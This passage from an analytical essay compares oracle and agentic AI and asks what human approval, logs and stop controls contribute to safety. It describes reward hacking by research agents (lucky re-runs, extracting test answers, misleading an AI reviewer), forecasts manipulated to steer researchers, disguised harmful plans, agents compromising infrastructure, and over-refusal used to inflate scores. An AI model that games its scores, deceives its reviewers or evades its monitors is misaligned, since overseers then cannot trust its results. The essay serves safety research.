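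4. So a system that learns from the results of its own experiments gets its reward for what its outputs bring about.

The sycophancy experiment shows the contrast. Suppose an oracle forecasts that a certain set of training examples will close half the gap. The researcher can train the model on them regardless, leave the forecast in a sealed file, and let a program compare the two numbers afterwards. If a research agent's reward is instead the fraction of the gap it closes, the path from its output to the trained model to the reward is the whole point of the exercise. Cut that path and the agent has nothing to learn from. (It may also find ways to raise the score without making the model any more honest, which is a separate problem.)

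This difference is real and bears on safety, but it separates forecasts from experiments, and oracles do more than forecast. If the researcher asks an oracle for a better set of training examples, the reply is clearly an answer, yet the only sure way to learn whether the examples are good is to train a model on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke's medical treatment already existed when someone asked about it, so people could test it whatever the oracle said, whereas here the answer itself has to be tested. Premise 3 applies to a proposed method just as it applies to an experiment.

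Only the first of the five arrangements safely avoids rewarding the AI for the effects of its answers. In arrangements 2 and 3 the AI supplies a program, and rewarding it for how well the program works means rewarding it for effects, as in 4 and 5. Alignment research needs new methods at least as much as forecasts, so most of what people would want from an oracle is like execution in this respect.

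Someone defending the distinction between the two kinds of AI could try to grade the oracle's proposals without letting them influence anyone. A machine could train the small model on the oracle's examples, record the score and delete everything else, with no person reading any of it. This would protect people from persuasion. But if the oracle's answer is a program, running it automatically is execution, so training would break the restriction that defines an oracle, even if the oracle followed it in use.

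Expert reviewers could score the oracle's proposal for promise instead of testing it. The oracle's reward would then depend on how its answer affects the reviewers, so training would favour whatever impresses them. This is a realistic worry, because models already learn to flatter users.

Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a version of the problem in which a low-bandwidth oracle chooses among research projects. They suggest funding both the project it picks and another chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turned out. Paying for the second project makes it possible to grade the oracle's answer, but only because people act on that answer.

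The most promising approach is to turn the proposal into several forecasts. The researcher lists some possible recipes, asks what each would achieve and uses the best. But unless the researcher then runs all of them, only the forecast for the chosen recipe ever gets a grade, and this creates a new incentive. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains it with an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. In terms of our experiment, suppose one recipe has a 50% chance of working and another has 25%. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it is honest, the researcher picks the first recipe and the oracle can expect:

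0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.69

If it claims that the first recipe has only a 20% chance, the researcher picks the second, and the oracle can expect:

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56

An AI judged on its forecasts does better by steering the researcher to the worse of two recipes, because that recipe's failure is easier to predict. The AI isn't penalized for its false forecast about the better recipe, since nobody finds out that it was false.

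Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more predictors and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. A predictor gains nothing by steering the researcher to an easier case, because the case becomes easier for all of them. Hudson proves that with a suitable rule for choosing, the researcher ends up with the best option and an honest forecast about it. In a toy environment, training on this difference in scores could also remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned. The main proof assumes that every predictor knows the true odds, which is demanding in research. The remedy is also more useful when a single experiment takes weeks than in our example, where each attempt takes 30 minutes of training and the researcher could run every recipe.

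Even if the forecasts are honest, a person or an AI still has to think of the recipes. A forecaster can rank a list of recipes, but the more of the creative work an AI does in writing that list, the more it is making proposals again.

The distinction also fails for systems that act, because a system can act without ever having been rewarded for the effects of its actions. A nightly backup program is a simple example. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a more ambitious one, an agent that works out which action would be best in an imagined world that differs from the real one in some chosen respect, then takes that action in the real world. In one version, people can revise the agent's goals while it runs, and the design suppresses its incentive to manipulate their revisions. Holtman treats the counterfactual oracle as another use of the same technique, so designers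 can also try removing an arrow from the diagram for systems that act.

### Scientist AI, and where the choosing goes

Scientist AI, proposed by a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the most developed recent attempt to build a system that doesn't choose outputs for their effects. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue for an AI that explains the world and estimates probabilities, with no goals of its own. They hold that probabilistic predictions can be turned into designs for experiments, so science would not need agents trained by reward. To deal with self-fulfilling predictions, they suggest having the AI forecast as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world, much as a counterfactual oracle does.

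*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more formal version. Its central component is a Predictor that learns from a fixed collection of records to estimate how probable any statement is. The records distinguish facts from claims. "The Earth orbits the Sun" can go in as a fact, whereas most text goes in as "this source said that". The aim is for the Predictor to explain why people say things without picking up their goals by imitating them.

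The central requirement for training is that developers never reward the Predictor, or prefer one version of it to another, because of the consequences its own answers have or would have. They may still penalise it for forecasting the consequences of an action badly. The requirement rules out releasing several versions and keeping whichever proves most accurate in use, because this would favour versions that make self-fulfilling forecasts, even if nobody intended it.

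In this design the Predictor can still forecast the effects of a forecast. For our bank, it would estimate the chance of a run separately for each number the newspaper might print, such as 10% or 80%. Ordinary code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, then looks for a number that remains correct after publication, and here 80% is the only one. Before releasing it, the scaffold compares the chance of harm if the forecast is published with the chance if it is withheld. Publication would raise the odds of a run from about 0.09 to 4, a factor of 46. If the designers had listed bank runs as a harm and set the limit on this factor below 46, the newspaper would get no forecast.

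So the system as a whole does take account of how its answers affect readers, but the criterion for doing so is in code that people wrote and can inspect, and training could not have shaped it. That seems a real improvement on an oracle rewarded for accuracy, whose influence on depositors would be hidden in its choice of numbers.

Whether training would really yield such a Predictor is less certain. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound of this form:

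chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ (largest share of dangerous ones among untrained Predictors with similar error) × (most that training can multiply that share)

They argue that very few Predictors would allow serious harm, because it would take a long series of coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot harming 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, with the Predictor wrongly approving every turn. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of those mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. That figure depends on independence, which the theorem doesn't assume. A Predictor that underrated slow psychological harm would make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason, and such a defect seems far more common than 1 in 10^20,000. Nobody can compute either factor in the bound directly, and the paper specifies what sorting facts from claims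 must achieve without giving a finished method for doing it. The paper also leaves out harms that follow from a single honest error.

For research agents, the more important limit is that the Predictor doesn't do the research. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026, hereafter *AI Safety*) describes a possible system in which an agentic scaffold proposes deploying a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the consequences, and a further layer checks the forecast against safety thresholds before allowing deployment. This system acts, so it could run the sycophancy experiment in arrangement 4, using a Predictor that has less incentive to influence anyone than an accuracy-seeking oracle has in arrangement 1. But something in the scaffold must still devise the patch or the experiment, and it may be an ordinary, untrusted AI agent. Bengio and colleagues say that such a system can be agentic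 even if its Predictor is not, and they leave the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work.

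## What a person between the plan and its effect contributes

In such a system, one component forecasts and another acts. Holden Karnofsky based a safety argument on a similar separation in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. The part that LessWrong readers discussed as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* distinguishes tools from agents. Both first calculate which action would score best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains the result to a person, including what the action would lead to and which other actions scored well, whereas an agent carries out the action.

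Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. Google Maps doesn't display a route to achieve some further goal, so it has no motive to trick the driver. Karnofsky thought this set tools apart from the oracles people were then discussing, which had goals of their own and needed confinement. But a tool still only answers questions, so it is an oracle in the broad sense, though it doesn't choose its answers for their effects.

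If a tool needs more data, it can recommend collecting some and explain why. Even Karnofsky, the tool's main defender, suggested that people could stop reviewing particular recommendations of this kind once experience had shown that the steps worked as intended.

### One changed line

Karnofsky noted that wherever programmers can separate a program's calculation from what follows, they can have the program either display the result or act on it. Critics saw this as a weakness, because changing the program's last step from "display the plan" to "execute the plan" turns a tool into an agent.

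One worry is that people who already have a safe AI that only answers questions will still build one that acts. Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that they will have an economic incentive to do so, because an AI free to act can do more, and do it better and faster. The spread of research agents since then suggests he was right. But this is a prediction about what people will choose, not an estimate of how much more dangerous an agent is.

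Another worry is that the danger lies in the planning. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* recounts a conversation about how hard it is to search for powerful plans that don't kill everyone. One speaker, John, thinks the problem lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search" and that people wrongly locate it in the AI that decides and acts. If he is right, an oracle that outputs a deadly plan has already done the dangerous part.

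Still, a deadly plan on a screen harms no one until someone carries it out. Both programs find the same plan, so if the tool is safer, it must be because of something the person does. Yudkowsky didn't deny that the tool was somewhat safer, but in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky he admitted that he hadn't got far in describing precisely what people gain, or how much, when someone approves an AI's suggestion.

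Much of the gain from having a person between the plan and its effect seems to come from five things that person can do. Engineers can restore some of them to a system that executes its own plans. Three common safeguards are an approval step, where the system waits for a person's approval; a log of what the system did; and a stop control.

| A person's contribution | What execution removes | Does an approval step restore it? | Does a log? | Does a stop control? |
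| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing beforehand | The moment when somebody can say no before anything happens | Yes | No | No. It comes too late for the first command. |
| Stopping partway | The plan's need for somebody to continue it | Yes, if the system asks again at each stage | Only if somebody reads it in time | Partly. Somebody has to be watching. |
| Adding knowledge and values | The judgement of someone who knows things the system doesn't | Only if the person can tell what the plan involves | For the next run | No |
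| Slowing things down | The time a person takes | Yes | No | Only while the system is halted |
| Bearing responsibility | A person who decided on this act | Yes, if that person understood it | It helps to show who decided what | Partly. Its holder may have to answer for not using it. |

### Refusing, waiting and stopping

Suppose the agent in arrangement 4 must wait for the researcher's approval before running each command. The system still executes the commands, but the researcher can refuse any of them. Since an AI can execute commands without removing the person who could refuse them, that removal can't be what makes running experiments different in kind from answering questions.

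Few people would want to check every attempt a research agent makes. Checking the roughly 150 attempts in Claude's run on deception would take a researcher about 25 hours, at ten minutes each. The researcher is more likely to approve the whole run at the start, and so would have one chance to refuse instead of about 150.

That 25-hour delay would have some value in itself. While the researcher reads, a colleague may spot a fault in the first results or remember that another team needs the server. But a timer could impose the same delay without a person, and the delay helps only if somebody uses it. Delay would also defeat the purpose of some work, such as high-frequency trading, where traders use software because a person would react too slowly.

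When a researcher carries out an oracle's plan by hand, the plan ends if the researcher falls ill, loses interest or has second thoughts, whereas an agent continues unless somebody steps in. A stop control lets people step in, but it works only if somebody notices the problem in time. OpenAI's July shutdown, for instance, came only after agents had compromised its infrastructure. Engineers could make an agent stop by default by having its permissions expire every hour unless somebody renews them.

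Answers don't always keep the safer default either. An editor can refuse to print a forecast of a bank run, but once it is published, no single depositor can stop the panic by staying calm.

### Plans that nobody wants to stop

Stuart Armstrong examined Karnofsky's proposal in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He assumed a superintelligent planner with no aims except the ones people give it. If people ask an agent to prevent human suffering, it might kill everyone, because the dead don't suffer. A tool would list that plan next to one for curing all diseases, and people would pick the cure.

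Armstrong doubts that the list would be so convenient, since it might contain many ways of killing or lobotomising people and no good plans. Even so, he thinks it would be valuable, because people would see that the AI had misunderstood them and could try to correct it.

He does find one advantage in a planner's dependence on people. Suppose the best plan by the AI's measure is to kill a long list of people. An agent could start carrying it out itself, but people following the plan would become suspicious after one or two deaths and stop, even if the instructions disguised its purpose. The plan would then achieve very little, so a planner that takes people's reactions into account has no reason to propose it.

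The same reasoning also favours some terrible plans. The planner drops the list of killings because people would stop following it, but it would keep an equally murderous plan if people wouldn't stop until it was too late. Armstrong concludes that people would in effect be requiring the AI to produce plans that are "ultimately seductive to the human race".

An example with invented numbers illustrates both halves of the argument. Each plan gets a score out of 100 for how much suffering it would end, according to the AI's faulty measure, and an unfinished plan scores zero.

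| Plan | Score if completed | Chance that people complete it | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kill people openly | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Cure diseases | 70 | 0.9 | 63 |
| Cure diseases for some years, then kill everyone | 95 | 0.8 | 76 |

An agent that nobody can stop would choose open killing. A planner that depends on people and maximises the expected score would recommend the disguised plan. If people got better at seeing through the disguise, so that the plan's chance of completion fell below 63/95 (about 0.66), the planner would recommend the cure instead. As an early comment on Armstrong's essay suggested, needing people's acceptance might make plans more reasonable. How much this protects people depends on how well they can recognise a bad plan while they can still stop it.

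Karnofsky's tool would not use the last two columns. As another commenter argued, it only reports which plans would score best if carried out. It would rank a plan of open killing first, and people would see it and refuse. Armstrong's argument therefore applies to a planner that chooses plans by what will happen once people have read them, such as an oracle following the outcome rule. Karnofsky's tool has no automatic filter against obviously murderous plans, but disguising them would not raise their scores.

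The filter can also work on agents. If operators watch an agent closely and would halt it after the first death, a plan to kill people openly is unlikely to succeed. But an agent might finish before they react, or disable the stop control, whereas a planner that only gives advice needs people to carry out the next step.

Armstrong argues that most plans a superintelligent AI could propose would go better if the AI also helped carry them out. The highest-scoring plans would therefore tend to lead people to ask the AI for more advice or release it from its restrictions, even if it had no preferences of its own. He judged a tool AI "slightly safer than a free agent AI, but not by much".

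### When the reader cannot judge the plan

People also know and care about things that nobody put into the system. A driver may avoid a road because a friend died there, without having to explain this to Google Maps. A researcher who reads the sycophancy program may notice that it uses conversations the team promised to keep private. When a system carries out its own plan, nobody contributes such knowledge unless the system's builders foresaw the need for it.

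An approval step helps only if the person understands what the plan would do. Armstrong thought this was nearly the whole problem. A superintelligence's best plan wouldn't contain the words "kill all humans". It would be a series of algorithms to run, laboratories to fund and emails to send, and people would depend on the AI's own summary of what these steps would lead to. Suppose its designers define a good summary as one that people will later agree was good. The AI could then recommend a plan that ends with rewiring people's minds so that they agree, and summarise it as a cure for everyone.

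People also couldn't choose the best way of summarising plans by comparing samples, because they wouldn't know what the plans would do. They could practise on toy problems and check a few real plans in detail. Armstrong considered such spot checks better than letting an agent act freely, but still a weak security measure.

Yudkowsky's example of a plan that nobody can assess is a DNA sequence that, according to an oracle, will produce a protein that cures cancer. People ask why, and find that they can't even confirm that the protein will fold into the right shape. His *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022) describes a more dangerous version, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they begin to build microscopic machines that can kill everyone. This AI sends its own emails, but an oracle could get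 the same result by telling a reader what to order and mix. In both cases, a person stands between the plan and its effect but has no idea what the plan is.

In the beaker example, the person's knowledge and values contribute almost nothing. The person can still refuse, but has no grounds for refusing this sequence and accepting another. Having a person involved also still adds a delay, though the delay is of little use if nobody knows what to look for.

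In practice people could check the plan in some ways, such as by consulting a different system. Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since made such predictions routine. The shape alone won't reveal everything the protein does in a body, but even people who can't read the plan can test the protein in a dish, then in mice, then in a few volunteers, and stop if something goes wrong. These tests should catch a protein that does visible harm early, but not one designed to seem harmless until millions of people had taken it, which is the kind of plan that Armstrong's argument favours.

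The program for the sycophancy experiment is much easier to judge. A competent researcher can read it, see which model it trains and on what data, and predict roughly what could go wrong. So even among answers an oracle could give, a person's approval contributes a great deal for some and almost nothing for others.

### Whose act it is

Responsibility is the contribution that lawyers have studied most closely. In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a second person's intervention normally relieves the first of responsibility for what follows if it is "free, deliberate, and informed" and the two aren't acting together. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the Cambridge Law Journal, examines how English courts have used this formula. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, for example, the House of Lords held that a man who supplied a drug hadn't caused the death of the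 user who chose to inject it.

Lawyers say such a choice breaks the chain of causation. Honoré explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) that the idea is that a deliberate act designed to bring about a result is usually among the best explanations of it, not that there is a physical gap in events. Honoré also thinks people would lose part of their sense of identity if nobody drew such lines. For example, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, the teacher, the doctor and whoever paid the grant.

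By this standard, a researcher in arrangement 2 who reads, understands and runs the oracle's program has taken responsibility for the experiment. If the oracle lied about what the program does, the researcher's decision to run it was not informed. Honoré similarly observes that we naturally say people who deceive or coerce someone caused that person's act, but we don't usually say this of people who only gave advice.

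The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that one person can cause another's voluntary act. In his view, the more predictable a reaction is, the less likely it is to break the causal chain. How strongly the first person pushed and whether they intended the result also matter. *Novus Actus and Beyond* supports Feinberg, partly because of the case of *Field*. The defendant secretly drugged a man for months to make him doubt his sanity, then encouraged him to drink a great deal of whisky, hoping it would kill him. The man died from the whisky combined with a sedative.

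The victim knew he was drinking whisky, but the Court of Appeal still upheld the murder conviction. It accepted that his choice wasn't informed because he didn't know why the defendant was giving him the drink. According to the article, this reasoning is strained. The months of manipulation seem a better reason to hold the defendant responsible, and under Feinberg's approach they count whether or not the victim's choice was informed.

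On Feinberg's approach, a person's decision breaks the causal chain only to a degree. If a researcher approves nearly everything an AI proposes, each new approval is easy to predict and does little to separate the proposal from its results. Ordinary judgement does give choices special weight, however. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in experimental psychology for Hart and Honoré's emphasis on choice and on abnormal events. So a person's decision matters to responsibility, but it doesn't sharply separate every answer an AI gives from every experiment it runs.

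These rules were made for two people, and a court can't hold an AI liable. The Law Commission of England and Wales, in *AI and the Law* (2025), warns of possible "liability gaps", where nobody is liable for harm an AI causes. It imagines a company whose AI writes and sends all its messages to investors and learns that false statements attract more money. Making such statements knowingly or recklessly can be a crime, but nobody checked the messages, so no employee knew they were false. If an employee had approved each message, a court could at least have asked what that person knew.

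Civil law may leave fewer gaps. In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (2026), Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted a statement of how existing English law applies. A summary by the law firm Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), compares the misuse of an AI to a stabbing. The maker of the knife is normally not liable, because the criminal made an independent decision. An AI developer probably wouldn't be liable for misuse either, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer should have prevented the misuse. But when an AI causes harm by acting autonomously, its developer or the organisation deploying it is "highly likely" to be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

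Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The law's text, in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, still allows them to present other evidence about causation and foreseeability.

Someone can therefore still be held responsible for harm when an AI carries out its own plan. Responsibility can move from the person who would have approved the act to the people who built or deployed the system, much as the law holds employers responsible for what their employees do. A log helps a court work out what happened. Requiring a person's approval can make matters worse if that person mainly serves to take the blame for a plan they had no real chance of understanding.

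### Stopping at oracles anyway

Even if approval steps and stop controls can restore much of what a person contributes, it might still be wise to allow oracles and ban agents. Steve Byrnes tentatively argued for something close to this in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019), replying to Gwern. He assumed that researchers could make superintelligent oracles that always gave honest and non-manipulative answers, which left the problem of whether society could resist building more dangerous systems.

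Gwern's argument implies that oracles will lose out to agents, which are more useful. Byrnes answers that people can ask an oracle how to build a better oracle, or how to design a safe agent, and do the work themselves. Byrnes adds that however capable a safe AI becomes, there will probably always be a less safe design that promises more, so at some point society will have to agree not to build it. Byrnes thinks society might as well stop at oracles, which could already help people invent new technology and think more clearly.

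Byrnes also expects the agreement to be easier to keep if it stops at oracles. A rogue employee could easily remove the code that makes a safe agent ask for permission, whereas turning an oracle into an agent should take more work. He concedes that this barrier is probably not very high. If the oracle already produces complete plans as commands, the employee may need to change only one line of code.

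The more persuasive part of the case is that the rule would be simple, and this argument doesn't need a difference in kind. Byrnes proposes that the most capable AIs should do nothing except "output pixels onto a screen", while narrower robots and automated systems could continue to act. Outside auditors would have at least a chance of checking that the rule is followed, which seems much easier than deciding whether an agent's impact on the world is low enough.

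Commenters replied that people who remain technically in the loop may make little difference in practice. One also expected companies to upgrade their systems step by step and insist each time that the result was still narrow AI. Byrnes accepted that the argument would be moot if no such agreement was possible. In 2022 he added a note that the essay no longer reflected his thinking. Leading laboratories now use research agents every day, so the rule would also have to end a valuable practice, which is usually harder than preventing one from starting.

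The rule is easy to check partly because it applies only to the machine. A laboratory would still comply if its oracle only displayed programs and an employee copied each one to another computer and ran it.

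## Acting on results that no person has yet seen

An employee who copies an oracle's programs to another computer also has to bring the results back, or the oracle can't improve on its first attempt. A research agent reads the results itself, so by the time a person looks, it may have run thirty more experiments, each chosen based on scores that no person had seen.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, write this loop as an equation, which in words is:

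next attempt = agent(earlier attempts, their scores)

In the sycophancy experiment, a researcher can inspect the first set of training examples before approving it. The tenth set depends on nine scores that don't exist yet when the researcher approves the run. This suggests an argument that execution differs in kind from answering:

1. People who approve a run in advance can examine only what already exists.
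2. A research agent's later experiments depend on results that don't exist yet.
3. So nobody can give informed approval to those experiments in advance.
4. An oracle's answer is complete before anybody acts on it, so somebody can examine all of it.

Premise 4 is true of the answer but not always of the experiments that follow from it. Suppose the oracle writes a program that trains a model on 100 examples and keeps doubling the number until the score stops rising. A researcher who starts the program on Friday evening has approved experiments that depend on results nobody has seen yet. But the researcher can read the rule and knows that every later run will use the same recipe with more examples. Nobody can read a language model this way to find out which experiment it will run after a score of 0.31.

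Premise 2 also has exceptions. An agent that runs one training job and then stops has executed a command without acting on any result. A distinction based on acting on results would therefore separate long loops from single steps, and its importance depends on what long loops achieve and how they go wrong.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 provide much of the evidence. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiment with nine copies of Claude. The experiment concerned a problem that people will face if AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. A small model stood in for the human supervisors. It judged which of two chatbot replies was better, making many mistakes, and a model eight times larger had to learn from its judgements. The aim was for the larger model to do as well as if it had learned from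 correct judgements. The measure works like the closed fraction for sycophancy, except that the gap runs from the small model's score to the score the larger model would get by learning from correct judgements.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of this gap. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had more time, working a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have worked 112. They were also free to invent methods. Anthropic helped them by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools for examining a model's internals. A second team of nine agents without these suggestions soon settled on a few similar ideas and did worse.

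While building the system, Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. This worked much worse than letting the agents choose ideas as they went. Many ideas that sounded well founded didn't work, and agents wasted computing time on them when they could have changed course after an early bad sign. Agents also did better without a fixed sequence of steps, because they could test a doubtful assumption with little computing time before starting a full training run. These are impressions from development, which the team didn't confirm at full scale. But they fit the finding that AI forecasts can't yet replace experiments, and they suggest that much of the agents' success came from reacting to results.

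The methods did not always work on other tasks or models. The best one carried over to tests on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. The team also used Anthropic's production training system to try a method on Claude Sonnet 4 that had recovered 0.78 of the gap on small models. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the larger model's preferences too crudely. A high score on small models is weak evidence about large ones, though this one failure doesn't show that the other methods would also fail.

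### Researchers who got only one try

The second study, by Chen and colleagues, covered ten faults in small models. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. For each method, an agent wrote a short paper, and other AIs checked the code against the paper and the rules. The agent then trained the model, a separate program scored it, and the result went on a leaderboard that all five could read. The agents proposed between 44 and 221 methods per fault. The best closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a measure of success instead of doing what people wanted. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw.

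Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

But the researchers never saw a score. Each proposed a method, someone else implemented and tested it, and the researcher had no chance to improve it, like an oracle that is asked only one question. The comparison therefore varies both who had the ideas and whether they could learn from results, so it can't show how people would have done with 150 tries. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a revised version of the study, describes the human methods as "one-shot" in its abstract and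 doesn't treat the result as a direct comparison.

Picking the best of many noisy scores also makes the agents look better than they are. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high on average. The researchers had only about four ideas per fault, so chance would inflate their best score less.

The loop may also work on larger models if it gets its results from them directly. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 fix all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The model trained on the best set scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is more encouraging than the earlier production trial, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, which covered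 only the ten faults.

### Gaming the score

An agent that sees its scores can also learn to raise them without doing the task. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit work for scoring as often as they liked, and none of them predicted what the agents would do. Some agents trained a model many times with different random settings, kept the version that happened to score highest and built on it. Some changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others found patterns that gave answers away; for example, the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often right. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which made the weak teacher unnecessary.

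When the team patched these holes, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours.

Chen and colleagues designed their later study to resist such tricks. For example, their agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers, and never saw the test questions. After each run an AI monitor searched the trajectories, the full records of the agents' work and reasoning, for cheating. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 trajectories, or 2.4%, and the team excluded them. In 26 the agent re-ran an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, in ten it built training data to imitate the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI that approved proposals, with some agents doing more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already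 worked. The true rate of cheating may be higher because the monitor could miss some cases, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

A system that only proposes experiments could have done some of this but not all of it.

| What the agents did | Does it depend on scores coming back? | Could an oracle do it in one answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-ran the same method for a lucky score | Yes | No, though it could advise a person to |
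| Worked out test answers from changes in the score | Yes | No |
| Used patterns that give the answers away | No, but scores show which patterns work | Yes, if it knows enough about the data |
| Ran the programs it was meant to judge | No, but it depends on execution | No, though it could ask a person to |
| Built training data that imitates the benchmark | No | Yes, if it knows the benchmark |
| Misled the reviewer | No | Yes |

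Of the 39 flagged trajectories in the August study, 13 involved no re-running, so about a third of the detected cheating was of a kind an oracle could do in a single answer. This kind of cheating misleads a reviewer, which is what people feared oracles would do. But the loop creates more occasions to cheat. An agent that makes 150 attempts gets up to 150 disappointing scores, and each is a new reason to look for a shortcut.

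Noisy scores make this worse. Suppose an AI judge gives the same essay 70 on one reading and 76 on the next. An agent optimizing for a higher score may then gain more by resubmitting the essay than by looking for new evidence.

Agents can also improve a score in ways that are within the rules but useless. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, twelve of Chen and colleagues' agents tried to fix ten safety problems at once. The submission with the highest score, 48 out of 100, achieved it partly by making the model refuse more harmless requests. The team had expected this and written a check against it before the run, so the winning submission scored only 22. Of the 73 submissions that failed some check, 69 failed this one.

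So step 3 of the argument is less damaging than it looks. Nobody could have approved the two-hundredth experiment in advance, but people could approve the conditions its result had to meet. This works only to the extent that people can foresee what might go wrong, and the weak-to-strong team could not.

Hiding some of the scores is another way to discourage gaming. Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI ran one loop inside another. In the inner loop, research agents improved programs using scores they could see. In the outer loop, another agent rewrote the research agents' code and kept a rewrite only if it did better on scores that the research agents couldn't see. In eight days without human direction, the outer agent tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. On a type of task not used to select rewrites, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that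 people had developed over two years. A long autonomous loop can reduce gaming, but people still need to monitor an agent that games nearly a third of its tasks.

### How much a person could read

Could people simply look at the results as they come in? Suppose it takes 30 minutes to read one trajectory:

1,601 trajectories × 0.5 hours ≈ 800 hours = 20 working weeks of 40 hours

At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, this would cost about $120,000. Half an hour is probably too little, since the trajectories were too long even for the AI monitor to read at once. It had to split them into chunks, summarise each one and then summarise the summaries. At OpenAI, agents do 3.1 workdays for each human workday, so researchers who did nothing but watch would have to cover about three hours of agents' work every hour.

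Reading a random sample is more practical. Reading 100 of the 1,601 trajectories would take 50 hours, and the sample would have a better than 90% chance of including at least one of the 39 that the monitor flagged. That would be enough to learn that cheating happens. But if only one trajectory contained something really dangerous, the sample would have a 6% chance of including it.

At five seconds each, a person reading only the scores could get through all 1,601 in a little over two hours and truthfully claim to have seen every result. This would add very little safety, because the score from a lucky re-run looks like any other high score. The distinction between seen and unseen results therefore matters only if seeing a result includes understanding how the agent got it.

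Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, came close to testing what a person contributes by reading results before an agent acts on them. Their agents, at Meta, built benchmarks for other AIs over ten rounds, using the scores from each round to make the next version harder. The researchers split one run into two copies after five rounds. In one copy, a person looked at the outcome and advised the agent what to do next, while in the other the agent continued alone. The copy with human advice ended with the harder benchmark. The researchers made this comparison on only one run, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

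Advice before the start also helped if it was detailed. On a benchmark about whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms, one AI scored 84 on the version an agent built from a one-sentence brief and 43.5 on the harder version built from full instructions and selected source material. However, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started with a researcher's idea to 30 that did not, and found no benefit from the ideas.

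The difference probably comes from how much people had decided beforehand. Chen and colleagues had already chosen and checked the tests, so their agents only had to do well on them. Li and colleagues' agents wrote the tests, and a low score could mean that a question was hard or that it was broken. A person reading the results can contribute more when the score doesn't settle what counts as a good result. Much of alignment research is like that, and Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to it.

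### Questions that stay inside the machine

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) gives a formal account of what changes when results no longer pass through a person. It uses "oracle" as theoretical computer scientists do, for any black box that a program can query, which includes systems that act. The simplest type, a stationary oracle, draws its answer to a given query from the same probability distribution every time. An agentic oracle can also pursue a goal by itself, use an environment such as a set of files, or both. It may break a query into smaller ones, use tools, judge the results and revise its plan, but the caller receives only the final response.

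Wang compares a stationary oracle with an agentic one that is equally capable of answering but internally handles some queries that would otherwise pass between oracle and caller. In the sycophancy experiment, a researcher with a stationary oracle asks for training examples, runs them, reports the score and asks again. After 150 attempts, 150 proposals and their scores have passed between them. A researcher with an agentic oracle asks once for a less sycophantic model and gets one reply. The experiments could be identical, but in the second case nobody outside the machine has seen the intermediate results.

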